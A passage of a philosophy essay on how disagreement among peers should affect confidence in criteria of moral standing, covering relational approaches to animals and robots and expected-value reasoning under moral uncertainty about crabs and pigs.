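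Elga adds that equal weighting doesn't always mean simple averaging, because we may have prior reason to trust one person more than another. As the philosopher Benjamin Sherman reads him, each opinion gets weight in proportion to our confidence in its source. If Nora gave her own opinion twice the weight of Karl's, her confidence would be about 0.63. But she would need a reason for the extra weight that was independent of her side of the argument about pigs.

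### Standing firm

On the *steadfast view*, someone who has judged the evidence correctly may keep their opinion even when a peer disagrees. Kelly at first defended a strong form of this view, on which disagreement threatens a belief only if the other side has good reasons that one has missed. He later defended a milder position, which he calls the *total evidence view*, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011). On this view, what we should believe depends on both the original evidence and what our peers make of it.

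His main complaint is that equal weighting makes the original evidence irrelevant once we know everyone's opinion. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of only 0.3 in some claim, but two peers misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. If they average their opinions, they both end up at 0.8, which on the equal weight view is now the reasonable credence for them. It is hard to believe that two people can make a mistaken belief reasonable just by averaging their opinions.

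Kelly still thinks that we must take our peers' opinions into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof, shows it to her colleagues one at a time, and hears from each that it fails. She should become less confident in the proof, even though it is sound, because she can misjudge proofs and her colleagues' verdicts are evidence that she has. But a genuine proof is such strong evidence that one colleague's doubts shouldn't move her halfway to that colleague's view.

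How far Kelly's and Christensen's views differ when applied to moral standing depends on what the evidence for a criterion is. Kelly agrees that two spectators who saw different horses win a close race should both suspend judgement, because how the race looked to each of them is nearly all the evidence they have. Much of the case for the sentience criterion consists of judgements such as Nora's that burning a pig wrongs the pig. If these are like the spectators' impressions, then even on Kelly's view she and Karl should both move their confidence close to the midpoint between them. A Kantian who accepts Korsgaard's argument from the value of rational choice may say that his evidence is more like a proof. On Kelly's view he could then stay more confident, but only if the argument is in fact good.

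Nora might instead say that she sees something about the pig that Karl can't see and that she can't put into words. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen similarly supposed that his political and philosophical opinions must rest on some insight that he can't communicate and that his equally able opponents lack. Christensen replies that van Inwagen needs some reason to think so besides the disagreement itself. Karl could just as easily claim an insight into why Artemis, the reflective being without feelings, matters.

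Both sides of a disagreement may also be reasonable. Ruth and Omar, who revised the same four claims about humans and animals in opposite ways, may each have made a permissible choice. Kelly thinks that the same evidence can sometimes make more than one credence reasonable, in which case neither person has to change theirs. Christensen doubts that someone can comfortably keep an opinion while admitting that the opposing one is just as reasonable. He imagines a doctor who is 65 per cent confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, while an equally good colleague is 65 per cent confident in a different diagnosis. The doctor can hardly justify the treatment by saying that his colleague's opinion is just as rational but isn't his. Ruth would be in a similar position if she approved a painful experiment on pigs while granting that Omar's view of them was as well supported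 as hers.

Some good epistemologists reject the conciliatory view, so by its own standard its supporters should also be less confident in it. Christensen told the online interview magazine 3:16 AM that he is less confident in it for that reason, though he suspects he is still a little more confident than it allows.

### Inherited opinions

Suppose Karl has three colleagues whose credence in the sentience criterion is also 0.3. If Nora gives all five opinions, including her own, equal weight, the average falls from 0.55 to 0.4, and she should think the criterion more likely false than true. But suppose she learns that Karl and his colleagues had the same teacher and hold the view because he did. She then has two independent opinions to weigh, her own and the teacher's, and the average is 0.55 again.

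The pupils may still be reliable. As Kelly points out, someone who adopts a good teacher's view may be right more often than someone who works it out alone. But the pupils' agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion. If they had partly reconsidered the question for themselves, the right figure would lie between 0.4 and 0.55.

Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation who studied at Oxford nearly all accepted a certain distinction between two kinds of truth, while those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. A count of opinions at either place would mainly have reflected who taught there. So Nora must also ask where her own 0.8 came from. If she learned it in a department full of Singer's admirers, her friends' agreement should reassure her very little.

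Independence can make a majority much more reliable. If 99 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If 98 of them copy the remaining person, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time. Elga accepts that if someone had 99 independent peers, that person's own opinion should count for a hundredth of the total. But if each person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, perhaps because they are all prone to the same error, a majority of 99 independent judges will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. The majorities that once accepted slavery may have shared such an error.

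### Whether opponents can be peers

The friends in the restaurant could check who had been right before. Nora and Karl have no such record, because they have no agreed answers to check their judgements against. Nora could judge Karl's reliability by his views on other moral questions, but she thinks many of those are wrong too.

Elga thinks this is typical of moral disputes. In his example, two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may let some terminally ill infants die, and how much rights matter, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be the one who is mistaken. She doesn't count Beth as a peer on the question, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to move halfway toward Beth's view.

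The obvious objection is that Ann is assuming she was right about souls and infants. Perhaps she should treat all these questions as one large disagreement and set aside her views on them. Elga replies that once Ann has set aside so much of her moral outlook, there is no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but they may disagree about whether that makes someone good at ethics, which is itself a moral question. The equal weight view then doesn't settle how Ann should respond to the disagreement.

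This shows that Ann needn't treat Beth as an equal, but it gives her no reason to think she is the better judge. She began by rating Beth lower for disagreeing with her, which is close to the procedure Elga himself called absurd. Christensen would ask whether Ann has an independent reason to think Beth made the mistake, and he thinks the parties to philosophical disputes are fairly often peers. *What does determining that a disagreement is not a ‘peer disagreement’ mean?* agrees with Elga that nobody can assess peerhood impartially. It also rejects Robert Mark Simpson's proposal to treat others as peers by default, and concludes that what a disagreement shows always depends on assumptions about who is reliable.

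How far Nora should lower her confidence therefore depends on what she should do when there is no neutral measure. Under one policy, she must lower it unless she has independent grounds for trusting herself more than Karl, so she should lower it considerably. Under another, she must lower it only if she has independent grounds for counting Karl as an equal, so she can keep most of it. The second policy looks too easy on her, since Sepúlveda could have used it to dismiss nearly everyone who thought that the Indians were free. But the first would require her to compromise with anyone whose whole moral outlook was different enough from hers, however cruel that outlook was.

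On Elga's view, people who mostly agree with us should move us more than distant opponents do. Nora disagrees with Chalmers about Vulcans, who have no good or bad feelings, but she can agree with him about pigs, babies and trees, which gives her plenty of common ground for judging him a peer. His dissent should therefore trouble her more than Karl's. But Nora and Chalmers would treat nearly all actual animals the same way, so giving his dissent more weight does little to settle the disputes with the largest practical consequences.

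### Deep disagreement

*The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin 2005, first published in 1985) gives a reason to think that some moral disputes can't be resolved by argument. Two people can argue about the best route to the shops because they share so much that they needn't mention, such as knowledge of the roads and a wish to get ice cream home before it melts. A *deep disagreement* arises when people differ over the framework propositions that normally stay in the background. Even if both are consistent, unbiased and well informed, each may then have nothing to appeal to that the other accepts.

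Fogelin's first example is abortion, where he says the central issue is the moral status of the fetus. The two sides can agree about when the heart starts to beat, when the fetus could survive outside the womb, and that human life is sacred. Someone who thinks that a soul enters the fertilised egg holds this as part of a system of belief based on revelation and faith, so an opponent would have to challenge the whole system to refute that belief. He concludes that no rational procedure can resolve such disagreements.

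Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, points out that people read this argument in two ways. On one reading, framework principles are by nature impossible to argue about. On the other, these particular people only lack common ground. The second is easier to believe, and it makes the depth of a dispute depend on who is having it. Bentham could use his comparison of the horse and the baby to argue with people who protected babies, but not with someone who was content to deny babies moral standing.

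In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, Richard Feldman (2005) argues against Fogelin that deep disagreements can have rational resolutions. He counts it as a resolution if both sides suspend judgement. This wouldn't tell anyone whether a fetus has moral standing, but it does separate how to persuade an opponent from how confident to be. Even if Nora could never find an argument that Karl would accept, she might still have to lower her credence from 0.8.

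### Interests as a reason to discount

Christensen allows us to discount an opinion for reasons that don't depend on the disputed question. If a mother says her son is the best violinist in his school, we can give her opinion less weight because parents tend to overrate their children. We know this without deciding how well the boy plays.

Someone who eats pork every day has a similar stake in believing that pigs don't matter, and we can see this without first deciding whether pigs matter. If Karl eats pork and Nora doesn't, his stake might justify giving his opinion half the weight of hers, which is how she would get to 0.63. But vegetarians have something at stake too. A person who gave up meat years ago, and quarrelled with her family about it, would not want to find out that giving it up had been unnecessary.

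It is also hard to say how large the discount should be, because no independent test could show how far eating meat distorts people's judgements about standing. With parents who overrate their children, a competition with judges behind a screen could show how badly they do so. The discount applies more clearly to opinions about pigs than to opinions about criteria. Bentham, for example, ate meat but still thought suffering was what mattered. His opinion may deserve some extra weight, because it went against his interests.

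All the philosophers who have written about these criteria are human, and all of them benefit from a criterion that gives humans the highest status. If this shared interest has biased them, they have nobody unbiased to compare themselves with, and averaging their opinions will preserve the bias.

### What surveys measure

Nora would need to know the profession's opinion to use it as evidence. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers a hundred questions, and nearly 1,800 took part. None of the questions was directly about what gives a being moral standing.

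One question was whether environmental ethics should be anthropocentric (centred on humans). Someone who answers no may think what matters is sentience, life or whole ecosystems, so we can't tell from the answers how support divides among the criteria.

Another question was whether it is permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances. About 48 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that it is, and about 45 per cent thought it isn't. Someone who believes animals have standing could still say yes if they share Bentham's view of killing animals for food, so this result doesn't show that half of philosophers deny that animals have standing.

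Survey respondents also said which beings they think are conscious. About 65 per cent included some fish, and about 35 per cent included some flies. These answers concern which beings would meet a criterion such as consciousness, not whether that criterion is the right one. Even with a survey on that question, Nora would still have to find out how many of the answers were independent.

### Where the lost confidence goes

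Suppose that Nora, Karl and a follower of Goodpaster agree that exactly one of sentience, rational agency and life is the correct criterion. Each has a credence of 0.8 in their own criterion and 0.1 in each of the others. If they count one another as peers and average their credences, each will have a credence of one third in every criterion.

Each is now much less confident in their original criterion, but that confidence has shifted to its rivals, and none of the three criteria is ahead. If support had been less evenly divided, one criterion might have led, but only because more people favoured it or favoured it more strongly. If Nora treats the others' disagreement as a reason to doubt that sentience is the criterion, she must also treat her own disagreement with Karl as a reason to doubt that rational agency is.

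## The proposal to give up the search for a property

Nora, Karl and the follower of Goodpaster all assume that there is a correct criterion to find, however much they lower their confidence. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for one, and that we can work out how to treat a pig or a pond without one. Most of these philosophers still ask who matters, unlike Sachs and Horta, who wanted to drop talk of moral status, but they don't want to begin by naming a property.

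### Birch's universal consideration

In 1993 the environmental philosopher Thomas Birch gave four reasons for abandoning Goodpaster's question. Suppose a woman buys a field and wants to fill in its pond to build a garage. If she thinks sentience is the criterion for moral standing, she may ask a biologist whether anything in the pond can feel. If the biologist says no, she can have the pond filled in without ever looking at it.

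Birch objected, first, that the search for a criterion presupposes that the Western project of dominating the planet is legitimate. The woman wants to know what she may use freely, and she assumes she is entitled to whatever fails the test.

Birch's next reason was that to find out whether pond life deserves respect, someone has to examine it closely and with an open mind, which is already a kind of consideration. Philosophers who investigate the question properly therefore give consideration, in what he called the root sense, to everything, including the things they later exclude. He also thought the history of the question suggests we should keep it open.

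His last reason concerned "deontic experience", his term for finding oneself under an obligation. He thought our obligations originally come from this experience, and that having it requires us to approach things attentively, without deciding in advance what deserves respect. The woman who relies on the biologist's report never gives herself the chance to discover that she owes the pond anything.

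Birch proposed *universal consideration* instead of a criterion. This means attending to things of every sort to find out what obligations, if any, arise from relating to them. It doesn't require valuing everything. The woman might study the pond for a month, conclude that she owes it nothing, and fill it in. Birch also wanted to keep the existing work on criteria, which he thought had produced useful rules for the everyday consideration of different kinds of things.

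The argument about method is the most persuasive of the four, because even a strict follower of Singer has to look at an animal before ruling it out. But it doesn't show that we should stop searching for a property. Goodpaster wanted to know which things we have reason to respect, whereas Birch's root consideration is the attention we give things before we know the answer. Someone could give everything this attention and still conclude that only sentient beings can be wronged. At the end of her month, the woman has to decide whether she has discovered an obligation to the pond or only grown fond of it, and she can't do that without some idea of what distinguishes the two.

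The complaint about domination applies to people who use a criterion to exclude, but not to Regan. He meant his criterion only as a sufficient condition, so it doesn't permit anyone to use the things that fail it. Deontic experience is also an uncertain guide, since slave owners met the people they enslaved every day, often without feeling that they owed them freedom. Birch could answer that the owners weren't attending in the right way. That is probably true, but we can say so with confidence because we already think the owners had an obligation to notice.

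### Weston's invitation

Anthony Weston accepted that everything deserves consideration at the start, but he worried that people who only pay attention expect things to reveal themselves too readily. A fox that people have hunted, for example, will hide from anyone who comes to watch it. Weston therefore recommended treating consideration as a practical invitation, in which people make room for a response and then adjust to what they find.

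He also argued that mistreatment can produce the evidence that seems to justify it, and called this "self-validating reduction". A hen that has spent her life in a cage too small to turn round in may seem dull and incapable, and people may then cite her dullness as evidence that cages do hens no harm. If they want to know what hens are like, they should give her some ground to scratch in and wait to see how she behaves.

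This is excellent advice, but Singer could accept all of it. It shows that a caged hen's behaviour is a poor indicator of what she can feel, without settling whether moral standing depends on feeling.

In *Before Environmental Ethics*, Weston (1992) denied that environmental ethics can reach a final theory and thought that people can only develop an ethic together with new practices. Weston (2004) later replaced the single expanding circle with many partly overlapping circles, each with its own centre, and described moral action as an open-ended negotiation among them. Negotiating with a crab can only mean noticing what it approaches and avoids and changing our own behaviour accordingly. But a thermostat also responds to its surroundings, and nobody needs to negotiate with one. Weston therefore needs some way to tell which responses matter morally, which is much of what people wanted from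 a criterion.

### Responding first and finding properties afterwards

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Coeckelbergh questions how anyone could observe a being's inner states or know which property confers standing, but he also has an objection that would remain even if both questions were answered. Elderly people who have Paro, a care robot in the shape of a baby seal, know that it is a machine, but they stroke it, talk to it and take care not to let it fall. If standing depends on inner properties and Paro has none of them, these people are behaving irrationally. Coeckelbergh thinks this answer dismisses their experience when it should help us understand it.

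Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, reverse the usual order of reasoning. They argue that we meet other beings in social situations and have to respond to them before we know what they are like inside. By responding, we decide which of them matter, and afterwards we "find" in them the properties that seem to justify the decision. For example, a family that names a piglet and lets it sleep in the kitchen is more likely to notice how clever pigs are than a farmer who keeps five thousand of them.

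They take this partly from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics comes before ontology, the study of what there is. On his account, another person's face appeals to me and makes me responsible for answering before I have classified her or worked out what capacities she has. Levinas reserved this appeal for human faces, but Gunkel thinks anything might take on a face, including a robot. Coeckelbergh is more careful and doesn't claim that we should treat robots as "others" in Levinas's sense. He says that whether they appear to us in this way is the point at issue. Both also apply the idea to farming. They think that language, technology and the lack of any social contact allow people to see a pig as raw material and avoid encountering it as a face.

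Coeckelbergh warns against simply replacing properties with relations. If philosophers listed the morally important relations, they would face the same doubts he raised about properties, since nobody can check which relations confer standing either. He therefore asks what makes it possible for a being to appear to us as one that matters, and his answer includes our language, our culture and our habits of living with that being. More recently, he has argued that declaring that a being has moral status helps to create that status.

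The approach claims both that people decide how to treat a being before they form any view of its mind and that the being's standing depends on what they decide. The first claim, which is about psychology, may well be true, but it does not by itself establish the second.

### What happens when people eat beef

Experiments can test the psychological claim. Gunkel cites a study by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, who had people work on a task with a robot and then told them to switch it off and wipe its memory. The robot was no more sophisticated than a basic chatbot, but it pleaded with them not to, and they hesitated considerably. Gunkel takes this to confirm that the social situation mattered and the robot's real properties did not. But pleading normally indicates fear, so people may have hesitated because they half suspected that the robot could mind being switched off. In that case,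 they were looking for a property and were misled about whether the robot had it.

A better test would change people's relation to an animal without giving them new evidence about its mind. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) ran such a test in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*. They suspected that people who enjoy meat but disapprove of harming animals reduce the conflict by withdrawing concern from animals and denying that they can suffer. They asked some participants to eat dried beef and others to eat dried nuts, then asked everyone to indicate their moral concern for animals and judge a cow's moral status and mental states. Loughnan and colleagues found that eating beef reduced both the obligation people felt to show concern for animals in general and the moral status they gave the cow. It also reduced the extent to which they ascribed to the cow the mental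 states needed for suffering, but only indirectly.

Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) asked people to read about a tree kangaroo in a distant country. The descriptions varied in whether the local people classed the animal as food, whether it was killed, and whether humans were responsible for its death. Classing it as food was enough to make readers think it less able to suffer, and this reduced their moral concern. Killing and human responsibility didn't have that effect.

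*Don't mind meat?* (2011) describes three more studies. In the first, people ascribed lesser mental capacities to animals they considered suitable for eating. In the second, meat eaters were motivated to deny minds to food animals when reminded of the link between meat and suffering. In the third, people who expected to eat meat immediately also denied animals' minds more, and doing so made them feel less bad.

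These results support Gunkel and Coeckelbergh up to a point. The participants learned nothing about cows by eating dried beef, so they must have changed their judgements for some other reason. The beef experiment also fits the order that the relational approach predicts, in which moral concern changes first and judgements about the being's mental properties follow.

The tree kangaroo experiment fits a different order. The label "food" changed what people thought the animal could feel, and that reduced their concern for it. They seem to have reasoned as Singer would, but from a biased estimate of what the animal could feel. Meat eaters' discomfort is further evidence for this. They would have had no need to deny that an animal could suffer unless they already thought its suffering was a reason not to harm it.

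None of the experiments shows what moral standing consists in. The cow was the same whether people had eaten beef or nuts. If her standing were whatever people ascribed to her, they would have lowered it by eating beef. Similarly, if jurors were more likely to convict a man after hearing that he was rude to waiters, we would learn something about how jurors judge, but we would have no more evidence that he committed the crime. Even calling the effect "denial" assumes that the cow has a mind for people to deny. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh need a similar assumption if they want to say that industrial farming hides something about pigs and isn't merely a different way of relating to them.

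### Fellow creatures

Cora Diamond and Alice Crary also reject the search for a property, but they don't think that a being's standing varies with its relations to others. Diamond pointed out that people don't infer from a list of capacities that they shouldn't eat one another. She develops the idea through Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, in which a character calls other people "fellow-passengers to the grave". A woman with a severe cognitive impairment may never speak or reason, but she has a human life to lead, and other people can recognise her as someone who shares their fate. Diamond, a vegetarian, thinks that people can come to see animals as fellow creatures in a similar way, rather than by noticing that a cow and a baby have similar mental abilities.

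Crary argues against moral individualism, the assumption that how we should treat a being depends on its individual capacities. Moral individualists suppose that we can first describe a being's mind in morally neutral terms and then ask what that mind is worth. Crary thinks such a neutral description is impossible, because we can't properly understand the behaviour of humans or animals unless we already have some sense of what matters in lives like theirs.

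Suppose care workers put a clown's wig on a man with advanced dementia and laugh at him, and he doesn't notice. He isn't in pain, and he may no longer have any wishes about how he looks. On Crary's view, they still wrong him as a human being, whether or not anybody loves or visits him, and anyone who sees only a patient in no distress has missed something that is there to be seen. She also thinks other animals matter simply as the kinds of creatures they are.

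McMahan could agree that the joke is wrong and explain why by appealing to what the workers owe to the person the man used to be. To rule out this explanation, Crary needs an example of someone who never had the relevant capacities, such as an adult severely impaired since birth. Many people will still think the workers would wrong her with the same joke, but others will be less sure, and the argument from marginal cases relies partly on their uncertainty.

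A further difficulty is that people can look carefully and still see different things. A couple may see a fellow human being in an early embryo while their doctor sees a cluster of cells. Crary can ask each of them to look again, perhaps with the help of a novel that brings out what they have missed, and people do sometimes change their minds this way. But if neither side does, each can accuse the other of failing to see. Like van Inwagen, each would then need an independent reason to think that the other lacks the insight.

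### Pencils and relativism

Crary can say that a whole society has failed to see what it owes to someone. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have a harder time saying this, and their critics accuse them of relativism. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, reconstructs their reasoning as follows: if I feel responsible for something, it has moral standing; I feel responsible for robots; so robots have moral standing. He objects that the same reasoning would give pencils moral standing, since he likes nice pencils and expects people to treat them with care.

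Adding that he has reflected on his feelings and wants to keep them doesn't help, and neither does replacing him with a society of pencil-worshippers. They can reasonably ask visitors to treat their pencils with respect, but they can't expect visitors to conclude that pencils matter for their own sake. Similarly, if some society thought that red-haired women had no standing, the rest of us wouldn't have to agree.

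Gunkel once accepted the charge of relativism, but in a sense he took from the communication scholar Robert Scott, for whom relativism means that people have to establish their standards together and keep renewing them. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh now also appeal to "ethical pluralism", the view that cultures interpret and apply shared norms differently. They add that once a community has established a being's standing, that standing is a social fact that no individual can change at will. The community's language also limits what anyone can intelligibly say about standing.

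This answers the case of the man with the pencils well, since his fondness for them establishes nothing in his community. It works poorly for the pencil-worshippers, and even worse for a society that holds slaves, where the slaves' inferior standing is also a social fact. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that their approach lets them criticise such exclusions by exposing the power behind them, as some critics of the historical criteria do. Perhaps they could add that a standard is legitimate only if the people it affects helped to establish it. But pigs can't help to establish a standard, so someone would still have to decide whether to represent their interests, and whether pencils should be represented too.

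Kęstutis Mosakas has pointed out a problem with the appeal to pluralism. Pluralists usually accept several basic values, whereas Gunkel rejects any values fixed in advance. If he does accept some, he must say which ones, and that question is much like the one he wanted to avoid.

### Whether the properties come back

Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the relational approach is really a properties approach, because how we relate to something depends on its properties. People cuddle Paro, for example, because it is soft and responds to touch. Sven Nyholm makes a subtler version of the argument. He thinks Gunkel is probably right that we don't usually establish what a being is like before working out how to treat it, but he says this doesn't show that its mental properties are unimportant to how we should treat it.

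Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to do without properties. In their approach, the properties that matter are those that appear to us within a relationship, since we have no access to what a thing is apart from how it appears. They argue that people project properties onto a being because of their dealings with it, then mistake this effect for the cause. They conclude that the properties approach has always been a disguised form of the relational approach.

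This may answer Sætra, who makes a claim about what causes our relationships, but it doesn't answer Nyholm, who asks what would justify them. Some of the surgeons who operated on newborns without pain relief saw them as unable to feel, and later research changed how newborns appeared. If properties matter only as they appear, it is hard to say why the later appearance was better. Coeckelbergh allows that some ways of seeing a being are better than others, and says we must judge this in particular situations. But here the obvious reason to prefer the later view is that the babies had been in pain, even while the surgeons thought otherwise.

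### Dung on what we cannot detect

The babies' case also shows that a property can matter while people are unable to detect it. Dung (2022), in *Why the Epistemic Objection Against Using Sentience as Criterion of Moral Status*, makes this into a general argument against philosophers who want to replace sentience with something easier to observe, such as behaviour or social relations. (He uses "sentience" for any capacity for conscious experience, but says the argument works for whatever property turns out to be the ground.)

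He compares sentience with the chemistry of water. Water would still be H2O even if nobody could test the chemical structure of most samples. Similarly, it would be unfortunate, but not contradictory, if sentience were the ground of moral standing and we couldn't tell which animals were sentient. Our difficulty in finding out whether a crab feels pain is therefore no evidence against the view that pain is what matters.

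Someone might accept this and still propose, for practical purposes, to go by how people respond to a being when they meet it. Dung argues that the difficulty of detecting sentience doesn't favour this test. If people's responses reliably go with sentience, they are an indicator of it, so sentience is detectable. If they don't, the test will pick out the wrong beings, given that sentience is the ground of moral standing. Dung says that if there were no reliable indicators of sentience, the rational response would be despair, not a new criterion. He doesn't think the situation is that bad, because we have better evidence of sentience for some beings than for others.

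The dilemma works only against someone who grants that sentience is the ground of moral standing, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh don't grant it. Dung has answered their doubt about whether a particular being is sentient, but not whether sentience is the right property to look for. He accepts that serious uncertainty about the ground would be a reason to use a test that suits several possible grounds. Anyone who proposed such a test could no longer object that sentience is undetectable, because the test would have to track sentience among other things.

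Some recent work on chatbots still relies on that complaint. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) describe the barrier to verifying consciousness in artificial systems as total, and propose to ask what obligations arise from people's bonds with these systems, whether or not the systems are conscious. One of their cases is Replika, a companion app. When the company changed its chatbot's personality, some users' mental health got worse. That is a strong reason for the company to be more careful for the users' sake, and it would be just as strong if everyone knew that the chatbot felt nothing.

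### Which relationship should guide us

Even if relations do confer standing, people need to know what to do when their relationships differ. *Thinking unwise* (Barrow, 2022) discusses Jibo, a home robot whose makers advertised it as something between a thing and a member of the family. If one family comes to love its Jibo and a stranger mistreats it, the paper asks how the relational approach could justify condemning the stranger, who has no relationship with the robot or the family. Moral standing is supposed to give reasons to everyone, but the family's attachment seems to give reasons only to the family.

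Barrow adds that the approach is as human-centred as the views it opposes. Gunkel complained that humans choose the criteria of personhood and then act as "judge and jury" over who meets them. Under the relational approach, a human still judges each case and can often decide whether to have a relationship at all, by inviting a being into the home or keeping it out. Barrow thinks relationists could accept this but would still be unable to guide anyone's actions.

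Gunkel and Coeckelbergh don't respond to Barrow in their chapter. They treat flexibility as one of the approach's strengths, since duties can depend on how we are related to a being, and they leave the connection with law and policy for future research. They are right that relationships matter. A woman owes her dog meals and visits to the vet that she doesn't owe to a wild fox. But she owes them because the dog can go hungry or fall ill. If she had bought a pet rock and promised to look after it, she would owe it nothing, however close she felt to it. Her relationship with the dog gives her special duties to it, but it isn't what makes the dog a being that can be wronged.

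### A forgotten dog and a beloved robot

A stray dog could be trapped and slowly starving in an abandoned warehouse, with no owner or name and nobody aware that it is there. If moral standing arises only from relationships with people, the dog has none. Yet a burglar who broke in and found it would surely have a reason, even before befriending it, to open the door for its sake.

A relationist can say that the burglar has a relationship with the dog as soon as he sees it. But a burglar who neither sees nor hears the dog might still have to choose between two doors to leave by. If he wedges one shut behind him, the dog will die, and if he wedges the other, it will escape. He isn't to blame if he chooses wrongly, but something bad will have happened to a being that mattered. A relationist could count this as a relationship too, because the burglar's choice affects the dog. But his choice also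 affects the dust on the floor, so this kind of relationship can't be what gives the dog standing.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh may reply that the absence of a relationship is itself open to criticism, as it is for animals on industrial farms, and that people therefore ought to have noticed the dog. But nobody thinks people fail in the same way when they don't notice the bricks in the warehouse wall, and the difference seems to be something about the dog. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) raises the same worry about artificial minds, that a being with no social life would be left out of moral consideration however rational or self-aware it was.

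Boomer, a military robot, is the opposite case. Barrow reports that the soldiers who worked with it became so attached to it that they gave it two medals and a funeral. Their grief was real. They wouldn't have done the same for another robot of that model, so they were honouring Boomer itself rather than its design or its makers.

Müller sensibly argues that objects like this have "derived moral status". It would be wrong to trample on someone's teddy bear or on a religious symbol because the person who cares about it has standing. On this account, a recruit who kicked Boomer in front of the soldiers would wrong them. Long after everyone who had loved the robot was dead, a scrap dealer could crush it without wronging it, though he might think he owed something to the soldiers' memory.

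Derived status explains most of what people feel about Boomer, though it is not moral standing. It can't do the same for the dog, because nobody cares about the dog. Suppose the warehouse is on fire, with Boomer in one room and the dog in another, and a firefighter who has never met either can save only one. The soldiers will be grateful if she saves the robot, and no one will thank her for saving the dog, but most people would think saving the dog was the better choice.

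A committed relationist may disagree about the fire. Anyone who thinks the dog matters for its own sake and the robot Boomer doesn't is relying on some difference other than how people feel about them. But the dog is both sentient and alive, and Boomer is neither, so Singer and Goodpaster can both accept that judgement and still disagree about the pond.

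## Weighing rival criteria by their probability

The builders will reach the pond before Singer and Goodpaster settle their disagreement about it, and a cook with a live crab on the counter has even less time. But people often have to act without knowing something important. A man who thinks a mushroom has a 20 per cent chance of being deadly won't eat it, even though it is probably safe, because dying would be much worse than missing a mouthful. Some philosophers think we should treat uncertainty about morality in the same way.

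Ted Lockhart defended this idea in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). He considered advising people to choose whichever act was most likely to be right, but concluded that they should also take account of how right or wrong each act might be. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord developed the approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They ask us to spread our credence over the moral views we find plausible, multiply our credence in each view by the value that an act has on that view, and add up the results. The total is the act's *expected moral value*, and we should choose the act that has the most. (They recommend other rules for views that don't supply comparable values.)

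Weighing the criteria by their probability can give a different answer from acting on the view we find most likely. Karl has a credence of 0.7 that rational agency is the criterion of moral standing and 0.3 that sentience is, and he thinks there is an even chance that crabs feel pain. If he acted only on the view he favours, he wouldn't bother to stun a crab before boiling it. Suppose that boiling it alive has a badness of 100 if sentience is the criterion and the crab feels pain, and that the minute's work of stunning it has a badness of 2 on either view. The expected badness of boiling it alive is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, which is more than 2. Karl should therefore stun the crab, even though he thinks it probably doesn't matter for its own sake.

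### The chance that a crab has standing

We can work out the chance that a being has moral standing by taking each criterion in turn, multiplying our credence in it by the chance that the being meets it, and adding the products:

P(standing) = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ

Here c₁ is the credence that the first criterion is correct, p₁ is the chance that the being meets it, and so on for the others. The formula assumes that exactly one criterion on the list is correct.

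Suppose that Nora, after her arguments with Karl, has a credence of 0.6 that sentience is the criterion for moral standing, 0.25 that it is rational agency and 0.15 that it is life. She is undecided whether crabs feel pain, but she is sure that they are alive and don't reason about what to do.

| Criterion | Nora's credence | Chance that the crab meets it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
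| Rational agency | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Life | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.45 |

A third of the total comes from a criterion that Nora thinks is probably wrong. Experiments on crabs could lower the total to 0.15 by proving that crabs feel nothing, or raise it to 0.75 by proving that they feel pain. No experiment could take it outside that range, because the rest of her uncertainty is about which criterion is correct.

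Someone who thinks that several properties each confer standing can give that view its own row. If Nora moved 0.2 of her credence from sentience alone to the view that sentience and life are each sufficient, the crab would certainly meet the new condition because it is alive, and the total would rise to 0.55. A criterion that nobody has thought of yet is harder to handle. If she reserved a credence of 0.1 for one and reduced the others in proportion, she would have no figure for the second column and could say only that the total lay between about 0.4 and 0.5.

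She might also give some credence to Mackie's view that nothing really has moral standing. That would add a line of zeros and lower every being's total, but it wouldn't change which act had the highest expected moral value, since on Mackie's view no act is morally better than another.

### From a chance to a weight

A 45 per cent chance of standing doesn't tell Nora how much trouble to take over the crab. For that she needs a moral weight, meaning how much the crab's interests count compared with the like interests of a human. Suppose the crab's weight is 0.1 if sentience is the criterion and 0.001 if life is, and that a human's weight is 1 on every criterion. (This assumes that rival criteria share a common scale, which is a difficulty in itself.) The crab's expected weight is then:

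(0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1) + (0.15 × 1 × 0.001) = 0.03 + 0.00015

This is about 0.03 of a human. If Nora could spare either one person or a tank of 40 crabs the same harm, sparing the crabs would count for more on these numbers. Someone who finds that absurd probably thinks 0.1 is too high.

The next table keeps the chances and weights fixed and changes only the credences.

| Person | Sentience | Rational agency | Life | Chance of standing | Expected weight |
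|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.030 |
| Someone evenly divided | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.017 |
| Karl | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| A follower of Goodpaster | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.016 |

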